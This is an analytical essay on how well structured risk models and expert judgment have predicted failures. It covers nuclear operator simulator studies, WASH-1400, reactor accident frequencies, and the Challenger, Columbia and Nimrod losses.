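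Each accident had a standard and a harder version. In the harder tube rupture, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed. In the harder loss of feedwater, two of the three water-level gauges stuck just above 12 percent while the real level fell to zero. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling once two gauges read below 12 percent, so a crew that followed it exactly would never have started cooling.

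The crews did not know in advance which accidents they would face, the staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw how the crews had done. Forester, Dang and colleagues report in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* that every team making predictions received the same information and could read the answers to the other teams' questions. For each task, a team gave a probability of failure, the factors that would drive it, and an "operational story" of what the crew would do and where it would have difficulty.

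The teams used 13 methods, many of which adjust a starting figure. Suppose a method starts with a 0.01 chance that a crew misreads a situation, and the analyst multiplies this by 10 for poor displays and by 5 for a complicated accident. A misleading gauge then raises the probability to 0.1 if the analyst treats it as a display problem, 0.05 if they treat it as a complication, and 0.5 if they count it as both. The NRC found overlaps like this between the factors in many of the methods.

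Other methods are built around stories. Analysts who use ATHEANA, from the NRC, or MERMOS, from the French utility EDF, look for ways an unfolding accident could mislead a competent crew, then judge how likely those circumstances are. Both families of methods count as structured risk models because they have set steps, but they leave room for judgment in different places.

### What the crews did

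*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a paper on this study and a later American one, lists the failures. The table shows the tasks that crews performed under both easier and harder conditions. Fourteen crews also faced the loss of feedwater, but simulator problems left only ten runs to analyse.

| Task | Failures, easier conditions | Failures, harder conditions |
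|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the steam generator with the burst tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Shut off a relief valve that has stuck partly open | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The first entry is slightly uncertain, because the NRC's summary says that all 14 crews managed the standard version of that task.

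The relief valve gives the cleanest comparison. All the crews had the same valve stuck open and five minutes to close a second valve behind it. The display correctly showed the first valve as open for half the crews, who all succeeded, and wrongly showed it as closed for the other half, who all failed.

In the feedwater accident, the crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that most never questioned the level readings, although the trends were on display. In the one crew that realized the gauges were faulty, an operator kept watching the levels and thinking about what the crew was trying to achieve.

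Crews that faced identical conditions also behaved very differently. In the harder tube rupture, they took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds to finish lowering the pressure after reaching that step. Times ranged from 2 minutes 22 seconds to more than 16 minutes, with the slowest crew spending five minutes in a meeting about a pump. Most of the methods assume one typical, well-trained crew and do not explicitly account for this variation.

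These failure rates differ from the rates at which real crews lose control of reactors, because the researchers chose unusually awkward accidents and set stricter limits than an ordinary PRA would. Several crews that missed a limit completed the task soon afterwards.

### How far apart the predictions were

The teams' probabilities for the same task differed widely. For the tube rupture, they typically spanned a 30-fold to 100-fold range, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each task. For the loss of feedwater, the range was about tenfold. The teams made the feedwater predictions after seeing how the crews handled the tube rupture, so they may have learned from it. Many also used the same rule for one of the calculations, which would have made their answers more similar whether or not the rule was right.

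The predictions were least accurate for the tasks with the strongest evidence. For the two hardest tube-rupture tasks (the stuck valve with the wrong display and the search for the leak without radiation readings), a notable number of teams predicted failure probabilities below the range that the crews' results supported. The same happened with emergency cooling when the gauges were wrong. Seven failures in ten put the true probability at roughly 0.45 to 0.9. Most teams expected trouble and predicted more than 0.1, but many predictions were still below that range.

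One team estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would fail to handle the stuck valve with the wrong display. If that figure were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be 0.025⁷, or about 6 in a trillion. The crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the procedure, but the team had assumed that a crew's diagnosis was complete once it entered the correct procedure, and that only slips in carrying out the steps remained. The NRC attributes much of the teams' underestimation to this assumption, which several methods allow.

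The teams ranked the tasks by difficulty more accurately than they estimated the probabilities of failure. For the tube rupture, their combined predictions put the four hardest tasks in the correct order. The predictions did not distinguish the five easier tasks from one another, and the crews' results did not fully distinguish them either. Individual teams did less well. Some gave all the tasks probabilities within a factor of 2 or 3 of each other, although their written analyses described some tasks as routine and others as full of traps. The NRC concluded that these teams had not checked their numbers against their own reasoning.

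No method consistently erred on the safe side. A method could give one of the highest probabilities for one task and one of the lowest for another. This matters to regulators, who often use a simple method for a first screening because they assume it will overstate the risk rather than understate it.

Most of the analysis teams overestimated the chance that a crew that had failed once would fail again. In the simulator, seven crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it within the next 25 minutes. They had more time, the flat trend lines made the broken gauges easier to spot, and they no longer had to try to restore the pumps at the same time. Analysts normally assume that a first failure makes a second more likely, because whatever misled the crew is still there. Suppose a fresh crew would have a 0.01 chance of failing, and an analyst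 thinks there is an even chance that the original misunderstanding persists and guarantees failure. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5.

Many teams set the probability of the first failure too low and that of the second too high, and a probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the two. If the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.05, their product would be 0.035. A team that gave 0.2 for each would get 0.04, which is close enough to look accurate. But a manager who relied on that team's breakdown would spend too little on the faulty gauges, which were the real problem.

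### Why zero failures leave so much room

The crews' results could reveal a wrong prediction on the hard tasks but rarely on the easy ones. The table shows the chance that 14 independent crews would all succeed, for different true failure probabilities.

| True failure probability | Chance that all 14 crews succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 98.6% |
| 0.01 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% |

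A clean record counts heavily against 0.3 and somewhat against 0.1, but it barely separates 0.01 from 0.0001.

The researchers used Bayes' theorem to turn the counts into ranges, starting from an assumption that favoured no particular value. After no failures in 14 runs, the 90 percent range for the true failure probability is 0.0001 to 0.13, so its ends differ by a factor of about 1,000. The factor is about ten after one failure in ten runs and about two after seven in ten. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions* reports that two different starting assumptions gave much the same ranges. However, both were meant to carry little information, and the lower end of a zero-failure range comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

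The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that simulator results give no strong evidence about probabilities much below 0.05 to 0.1. Many of the human errors in an ordinary probabilistic risk assessment are less likely than that, so two teams could disagree a hundredfold about the probability of error on an easy task and both be consistent with the data.

The researchers also ranked the tasks by difficulty, counting near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. Lowering the pressure ranked as harder than finding the leak in the standard tube rupture, although one crew failed at each. The ranking involves judgment, so it is less objective than a count of failures, but the researchers settled it before comparing it with any predictions.

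### The same method in different hands

With rare exceptions, only one team applied each method in the Halden study, so disagreements between methods could have come from the methods or from the teams. A follow-up study on an American training simulator was designed to separate the two. Nine teams made predictions for four crews, with at least two teams using each of the four main methods (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*).

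*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) also addressed two complaints about the Halden study. Some teams had felt handicapped because they could not visit the simulator or interview operators, and others doubted that they could predict how European crews would behave. This time the teams visited the plant, watched a crew in training and talked to the trainers.

| Task | Crews that failed |
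|---|---|
| Stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump after the loss of cooling water | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst steam generator tube just after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start emergency cooling while a false flow reading hides the loss of feedwater | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a burst tube with no complications | 0 of 3 |

Most of the teams ranked the tasks correctly or swapped only the two hardest. Many still set the probability for the hardest too low.

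Teams that used the same method usually got results within about a factor of ten of each other. Across all nine teams, results for three of the four tasks varied about 10-fold to 30-fold, so in this small sample much of the apparent difference between methods could come from the people applying them. Liao and colleagues call analysts' decisions about how to apply a method a major source of variation.

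The instructions left many of these decisions open. In some methods, analysts read the failure probability off a curve that falls as the time to spare grows, so analysts who disagree by a few minutes about how long the crew needs can get very different answers. Two teams gave the crews no credit for noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which raised the teams' estimated failure probability for the simplest task. One of them also misunderstood what counted as failure in a harder task and so gave it too low a probability. Detailed instructions could remove some of this variation, but analysts would still have to judge how confusing a situation is.

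The nine teams' estimates varied most for the simplest task. All the teams ranked it easiest, but their failure probabilities ranged over about three orders of magnitude because two estimates were far below the rest. Liao and colleagues think the profession has no agreed figure for how often a crew fails in good conditions. The other estimates start from that base rate.

Agreement among the teams did not guarantee accuracy either. The researchers defined a fifth task for crews that did not shut the reactor down by hand before it shut down automatically. Eight of the nine teams gave it probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, and two gave exactly the same number. Every crew shut the reactor down by hand, so the task never arose and the estimates could not be checked.

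Some estimates of total error probability also looked reasonable for the wrong reasons. Most methods add the chance of misjudging the situation to the chance of carrying out the response incorrectly. When a false flow reading hid the loss of feedwater, one team's total came mainly from errors in carrying out the response, although the hard part was diagnosing the problem. A plant that acted on this analysis would have trained its operators on switches they already knew how to use.

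### Stories that came true and numbers that did not

The assessors gave more weight to each team's qualitative account than to its probabilities, because the crews' behaviour was much richer evidence than the small number of failures. The two studies are unusual in this respect, since most tests of forecasting score only the numerical predictions.

Methods in which analysts looked for specific ways to fail gave better accounts. According to the NRC, the stories these methods produced often matched what the crews went on to do. Methods in which analysts rated a fixed list of factors sometimes missed an important influence because it wasn't on the list. The list-based methods did better on tasks where the hard part was carrying out an action, and the story-based methods did better where the hard part was deciding what to do.

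Better accounts of an accident did not reliably lead to better probability estimates. Forester and colleagues describe cases in which the ATHEANA team's account was good but its estimate was not. The team's numerical predictions for the tube rupture mostly matched the crews' performance poorly. After the team saw the results and learned how the Halden crews worked, its predictions for the loss of feedwater matched very closely. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that judgment improves with feedback, although the second accident may also have suited the method better. Some other teams did worse on the second accident than on the first.

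The two families also let outsiders check different parts of the reasoning. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic in a list-based method, but the ratings behind it may have no recorded basis. A plant engineer can read the account from a story-based method, recognise the trap and fix the display or the procedure. But converting the story into a number depends on expert judgment, and two teams that agreed on the story might still choose different numbers.

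The NRC therefore recommended hybrid methods, in which the analyst first searches widely for ways the crew could go wrong, then uses a more structured rule to turn the findings into a probability of error. It also recommended rating scales with described examples at each level, and a final check that tasks that appear harder have higher probabilities. With the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by the power industry, it began to develop such a hybrid, called IDHEAS. Studies of clinicians support a similar division of labour, in which people collect the information and a rule combines it. In the Halden results, however, no method consistently did better than the others, so the case for the hybrid rested on combining their strengths, and the hybrid itself still had to be tested.

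These stories differ from the usual expert narrative because each team followed a method, knew it would be scored, and had to attach a number to its story. The result shows that written reasoning inside a structured analysis can capture what a list of factors misses, but it does not show how well an expert would do without a method.

### Whether comparisons can survive wrong totals

Critics of quantitative risk assessment can cite these results as evidence that engineers rely on numbers they have never validated. One reason the NRC gave for the Halden study was that the methods needed to be validated before decision-makers relied on them. By then, PRAs had contained human error probabilities for decades.

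Defenders of PRA usually argue that it is more useful for comparing designs than for stating how safe one of them is. Vesely and colleagues advise using it this way when failures may depend on each other. If an analyst makes every probability ten times too low, the ratio between two designs stays the same, so the better design and the most valuable repair still rank first.

The simulator studies partly support this defence. Most of the Halden teams gave the stuck valve with the wrong display a much higher failure probability than most other tasks, so they would have correctly alerted a plant to that display. But the team that predicted 0.025 made little distinction between the two displays, although all seven attempts failed with the wrong display and none failed with the other. The defence also requires errors to be consistent across tasks, and in these studies they were not. A method that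 underestimates the failure probability for one design and overestimates it for another can rank the two in the wrong order.

Comparing designs is also harder when the differences are small. The teams could rank tasks that nearly every crew failed above tasks that nearly every crew passed. But engineers choosing between two good designs may be comparing failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003, and the simulators could not show whether any method can distinguish them. Evidence on the total frequency of accidents has to come from operating plants.

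The Halden study did not test one of the hardest parts of risk analysis, which is identifying what could go wrong. The researchers told the teams which accident would happen, which gauges would break and which tasks to assess. Forester and colleagues point out that the study did not fully test what is supposed to be ATHEANA's main strength, its search for dangerous combinations that nobody has listed. Analysts of a new technology have to identify possible failures themselves before they can estimate the effects.

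Neither study included a group of experts with no method. A handful of experienced simulator trainers could have received the same information, written down what they expected the crews to do, and given a direct estimate for each task. Without such a group, the results can show each method's weaknesses but not whether any method beat an informed guess. The comparison would have taken little extra work, since the crews' runs were already on record. It might also have reflected badly on the methods, because the NRC found that every method still depended heavily on its users' judgment and that some teams improved their predictions by going beyond the instructions.

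## Operating records in nuclear power and aerospace

The simulator studies tested human error one task at a time. Testing a risk model's overall estimate requires data from years of real operation, including accidents. Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle provide such data, and in each case engineers had estimated the risk before the accidents happened.

### Reactor safety before 1975

For two decades American engineers argued for the safety of reactors mostly in prose. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Wellock (2021), describes their reasoning. Designers picked a severe accident, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and showed with generous margins that the plant would survive it. They then added independent barriers in case something failed. The last was the containment building around the reactor, and they reasoned that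 as long as it held, even the worst accident would harm nobody outside.

Engineers who wanted a probability usually chose one in a million. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

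In the 1960s, the regulatory staff thought two estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident were useless, and the AEC did not publish them. One firm used the short operating record and could conclude only that the chance was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The second estimate combined judgment, failure data and system diagrams, and came out between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion.

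The narrative case for reactor safety weakened in 1966, when experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might melt through its steel vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that one was very unlikely, which is a claim about probability.

The nuclear industry's early probability estimates were no more reliable than its written judgments. General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, put it at about 1 in 1,000 because he allowed for a single cause that could disable every backup. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Experts in three countries gave figures between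 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 General Electric calculation that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million a year. The company argued that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and it multiplied 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01. This assumes that the subsystems fail independently. If a shared cause disabled all three once in 1,000 years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about a thousand times higher.

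### What the Reactor Safety Study calculated

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often cited as WASH-1400. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They traced the ways a core could melt and the ways the systems that contain radioactivity could fail.

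In May 1973, before he had done much fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. The August 1974 draft's estimate for a core melt was 1 in 17,000. The two figures don't describe quite the same event, since many core melts would harm few people. Still, Wellock regards the first as mostly judgment and says that the second surprised even Rasmussen. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post on the study's record, gives the final report's figure as about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years.

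The trees also changed the ranking of dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of the largest pipe, but Rasmussen's team traced most of the risk to small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause. This is the strongest evidence for decomposition in the nuclear record, because the same people changed their view after building the model.

The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, with 100 plants running, and in a car accident at 1 in 4,000. It listed both figures in one table, although the car figure came from counting deaths and the reactor figure from multiplying estimates. The study gave the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way.

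### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and defenders. They accepted the study's method but rejected much of its arithmetic (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

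The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the NRC, called fault trees and event trees sound and urged the agency to use them more widely. The study had mapped many accident sequences and shown which mattered most. For one reactor type, it found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt, and plants with that valve had since dealt with the problem.

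However, the reviewers could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study raised its estimate by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident and by using cautious assumptions from regulation, but lowered it by handling common causes poorly and perhaps omitting accidents. The reviewers doubted its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the data were thin and the team had used wrong statistical methods.

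One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove. Others thought the review too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports the Electric Power Research Institute's conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily by much.

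Lewis and colleagues also found the study "inscrutable" because a reader could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. This undercuts a standard argument for structured models, that they expose their reasoning to criticism, since they do so only if their authors write them up clearly.

The reviewers also had some respect for direct judgment, noting that racetrack odds, which are the judgments of experienced people, agree remarkably well with the results over time. Nobody has comparable experience with core melts. In 1979 the NRC partly rejected its own study and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

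### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling malfunction and human error melted part of the core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*. Coolant escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The operators believed the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling.

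The Reactor Safety Study had ranked this kind of accident high among reactor risks. It listed small leaks, disturbances that require a shutdown, and human error among the main contributors. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. In this case the model's results were a useful warning, and the NRC failed to act on it.

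The warning was less specific than it seems in hindsight. "Small failures and human error" covers a great many accidents, and the team had analysed reactors from two other manufacturers, so its trees did not describe this plant. The idea did not depend on a full model either. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC's design accidents overlooked small mishaps, although it was also lobbying for looser containment rules at the time. The study added an estimate of how much these mishaps mattered.

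The record is weaker evidence about the total accident rate. American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. If the rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of an accident was about 2.5 percent. At the top of the study's error band, 1 in 4,000, it was about 12 percent. An accident was therefore more than 4 times as likely at the higher rate, so the one that happened is suggestive evidence for that rate but far from proof.

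Near misses can add evidence when the operating record is short. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC report whose analysts screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. They picked out 52 significant events and used risk models to estimate how close each had come to damaging a core. This method gives regulators far more to learn from than one accident, but its estimates depend on the models.

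### Counting accidents against predictions

Since then, the world's reactors have run long enough for analysts to compare predictions with experience. They usually compare core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel overheats so badly that it could endanger the public if its radioactivity escaped. The result depends on which accidents and reactors they count.

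Raju counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, including three at Fukushima in 2011. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists three significant accidents. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a reply to critics of risk models by four NRC staff members (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), collects several other counts.

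| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage in boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 | Siu and colleagues |
| Core damage in any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | Siu and colleagues |
| Significant melting in a commercial reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 | Raju |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 | Raju |
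| Accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 | Siu and colleagues |
| Core damage in US light water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 | Siu and colleagues |
| "Significant accidents", with Fukushima as one | 3 | 18,500 | 6,200 | World Nuclear Association |

Estimates of how often reactors have accidents span a factor of ten, although nobody disputes that the main accidents happened. Fukushima is rightly counted as three accidents when estimating how often a reactor melts down, since all three reactors are also included in the total reactor-years, but a statistical test that assumes accidents are independent is better served by counting it as one, because a single tsunami caused all three. The severity threshold matters as much. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, a 2014 reconstruction of the record, gives a five-year frequency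 of 14 percent for an accident at the highest rating and 67 percent for one at level 4 or above.

Raju compared his count with the accident rates that manufacturers calculated for new reactors. Areva's figure for its EPR design was about 1 accident in 1.4 million reactor-years (7.08 in 10 million). At that rate, past reactors would have been expected to have about 0.01 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. He concluded that the chance of Areva's figure being right was about 5 in a trillion trillion.

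The reactors that melted were not EPRs, so their record refutes a claim about EPRs only if the new design is not much safer than the old ones. Raju therefore repeated the calculation with accident rates that fell steadily over time, and the chance remained far below one in a trillion. But he assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Even with the full 50-fold improvement, eight accidents would imply a current rate of about 1 in 24,000, nearly 60 times Areva's figure. His assumption therefore ruled out most of the improvement Areva claimed before he considered the accident data. His result is strong evidence that Areva's claim requires an extraordinary improvement in safety, but it cannot show whether that improvement occurred.

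American reactors allow a fairer test, because analysts modelled plants that were running. Siu and colleagues collected accident risk estimates for 61 of them, ranging from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. At that average, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17 percent, so Three Mile Island doesn't show that this average is too low. If the same rate applied worldwide, the chance of six or more accidents would be about 1 in 7,000. Either reactors elsewhere and in earlier decades were more dangerous than American plants are today, or the models underestimate the risk.

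Siu and colleagues argue that pooling all reactors treats them as if they shared one design and one way of operating, and ignores decades of repairs made after accidents and risk studies. Even among American boiling water reactors, risk estimates differ more than tenfold. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and tested whether the industry learns from past accidents. They detected little or no learning, depending on which accident list they used. With so few accidents, though, their test could easily miss a real improvement.

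If every plant is unique, as the NRC staff argue, no plant will ever run long enough to test its own model, and analysts can always set aside accidents elsewhere. Siu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a large gap between the global record and the models can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine how they model.

The individual estimates in the risk models have a better record than the overall risk figures. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in earlier studies broadly matched later operating data, as did the reliability estimates for four of the five safety systems that the NRC could compare. Early analysts' estimates of how often accidents begin were too high where they relied on expert judgment. The main remaining sources of large errors are therefore the rule for combining the estimates and the accidents that nobody included.

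### Hazards judged too unlikely to matter

Accidents missing from the risk models often came to light one at a time. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how one event could damage many cables at once. The Reactor Safety Study analyzed fire only briefly, and detailed fire models appeared only in later studies. In 1990 French analysts reported that a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down as at full power. Earlier models had mostly covered reactors at full power. Analysts using structured methods can therefore find gaps in their models without an accident to prompt them, although they found this one only 15 years after the Reactor Safety Study.

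Fukushima exposed the most serious gap. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 85 billion

The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the emergency diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi at once. Adding just one branch to the risk model, for a wave high enough to flood the site, would have given a better estimate, and the probability of that wave would have dominated the result. Engineers have to estimate that probability from sparse records of past tsunamis and the judgment of earthquake experts, because it can't be calculated from data on pumps and valves.

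Any risk model that left out the tsunami was wrong, but the failure at Fukushima was mainly institutional. The Japanese parliament's 2012 investigation found that the operator and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They had judged this too unlikely to act on, or had put off deciding.

Hindsight also affects how we judge risk models, because any regulator has a long list of unlikely hazards and we remember the one that occurred. Siu and colleagues argue that an accident doesn't prove that a model was wrong to rank it as improbable, just as rolling a double six doesn't prove that the dice are loaded. That is fair for one accident, but only if the analysts had included the hazard and given a reason for its low probability. Westinghouse did include floods, winds and earthquakes in its study of the AP1000 reactor, but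 dismissed their risk as small compared with that of internal failures. The evidence for how often such events occur will always be much weaker than the evidence for how often pumps fail.

### What managers and engineers believed about the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

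NASA lost Challenger on the 25th Shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and 0.025 percent by the managers', so the accident favoured the engineers' estimate by about 890 to 1. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

Neither figure came from a full risk model. The managers relied on earlier successes and on their confidence in the care NASA took with crewed flights. The best simple evidence was the failure rate of earlier rockets. A safety officer at the launch range had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature rockets, and that special care might get the rate slightly below 1 in 100. An outsider who knew only the 1 in 24 rate could have come within a factor of three of the Shuttle's eventual loss rate.

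Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre gave 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000 and managers 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant gave 1 or 2 in 100. The engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, but even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was about a one in four chance of no such loss. We therefore cannot tell from the record which engineers were right.

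The engineers' expert judgment about the Shuttle as a whole was good, but NASA preferred the judgment of people who worked less closely with the hardware.

### The O-ring data

Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but they work poorly when cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. The forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Managers pressed the engineers for proof, and the company reversed its advice.

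The discussion that evening focused on the seven earlier flights on which O-rings in these joints had shown heat damage. Those flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and seemed to show no pattern, but a pattern appeared when the 16 undamaged flights were included.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

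If temperature had no effect on damage, the chance that the four coldest of these 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the same 23 flights to estimate the risk of launching at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. They fitted a curve relating damage to temperature and combined it with estimates of the chance that gas would then get past both the main seal and its backup. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. The two boosters had six such joints in total, so 13 percent corresponds to about 2.3 percent per joint if the joints failed independently.

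The calculation extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the statisticians did it after they knew what had happened. But Thiokol's engineers had raised the issue of temperature before the launch, and the table uses only data that NASA had that evening. A simple count of all the flights would have supported the engineers' advice, which is a modest but convincing case for structured analysis. The engineers were right, but their narrative argument was incomplete, and managers treated its gaps as a reason to fly.

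A formula could also give people false confidence. NASA had seen hot gas erode O-rings on earlier flights and fitted a curve to predict the depth of the erosion. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth that would cause failure, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. He added that some of the measured erosion was twice as deep as the curve predicted, so the formula could not justify the officials' confidence.

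### The tiles and Columbia

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic models. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They divided the underside of the craft into zones. For each zone, they assessed how likely it was that debris would hit a tile or its glue would fail, how likely neighbouring tiles were to come off too, how much heat would reach the structure, and what lay beneath the tiles.

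Researchers estimated that tile failure would destroy a Space Shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, roughly a tenth of its total risk. About 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the tile risk. Some of these were above critical equipment rather than in the hottest places. The researchers recommended inspecting the bonds of the riskiest tiles and strengthening the insulation on the external fuel tank, because pieces that broke off could hit the tiles.

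On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on re-entry after a piece of foam insulation from the external tank had struck its left wing during launch. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified this source of danger in a study they first delivered to NASA in 1990. However, their model covered only the tiles, and the foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, so their figure of 1 in 1,000 was not meant to include this accident.

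NASA had more than one warning. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers ran a program that predicted debris damage to tiles, and its results suggested that the foam might have penetrated the tiles completely. They discounted this because the program usually overstated damage. But the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the program, so the results were not reliable evidence for or against serious damage. Managers declined requests for photographs of the wing in orbit, which could have provided direct evidence of its condition.

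Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts led by Teri Hamlin used the latest risk model to calculate how risky earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) gives the estimated chance of losing the Shuttle as about 1 in 10 on early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been far too optimistic for the Shuttle they were flying at the time.

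If the chance of losing the shuttle on each early flight really was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row before Challenger was about 8 percent. NASA took that run as evidence of safety, but most of it may have been luck. The reconstruction deliberately uses hindsight, since the analysts knew which parts had failed, so it is a poor test of foresight. It is still a good measure of how much risk a short record of success can hide.

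### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, had been in service for more than 30 years when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

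The aircraft had recently received a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe enough to fly. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The safety case had some structure because it listed and rated hazards, but it relied on a written verdict for each one and did not combine them into a probability of losing the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that it "missed the key dangers" and that careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

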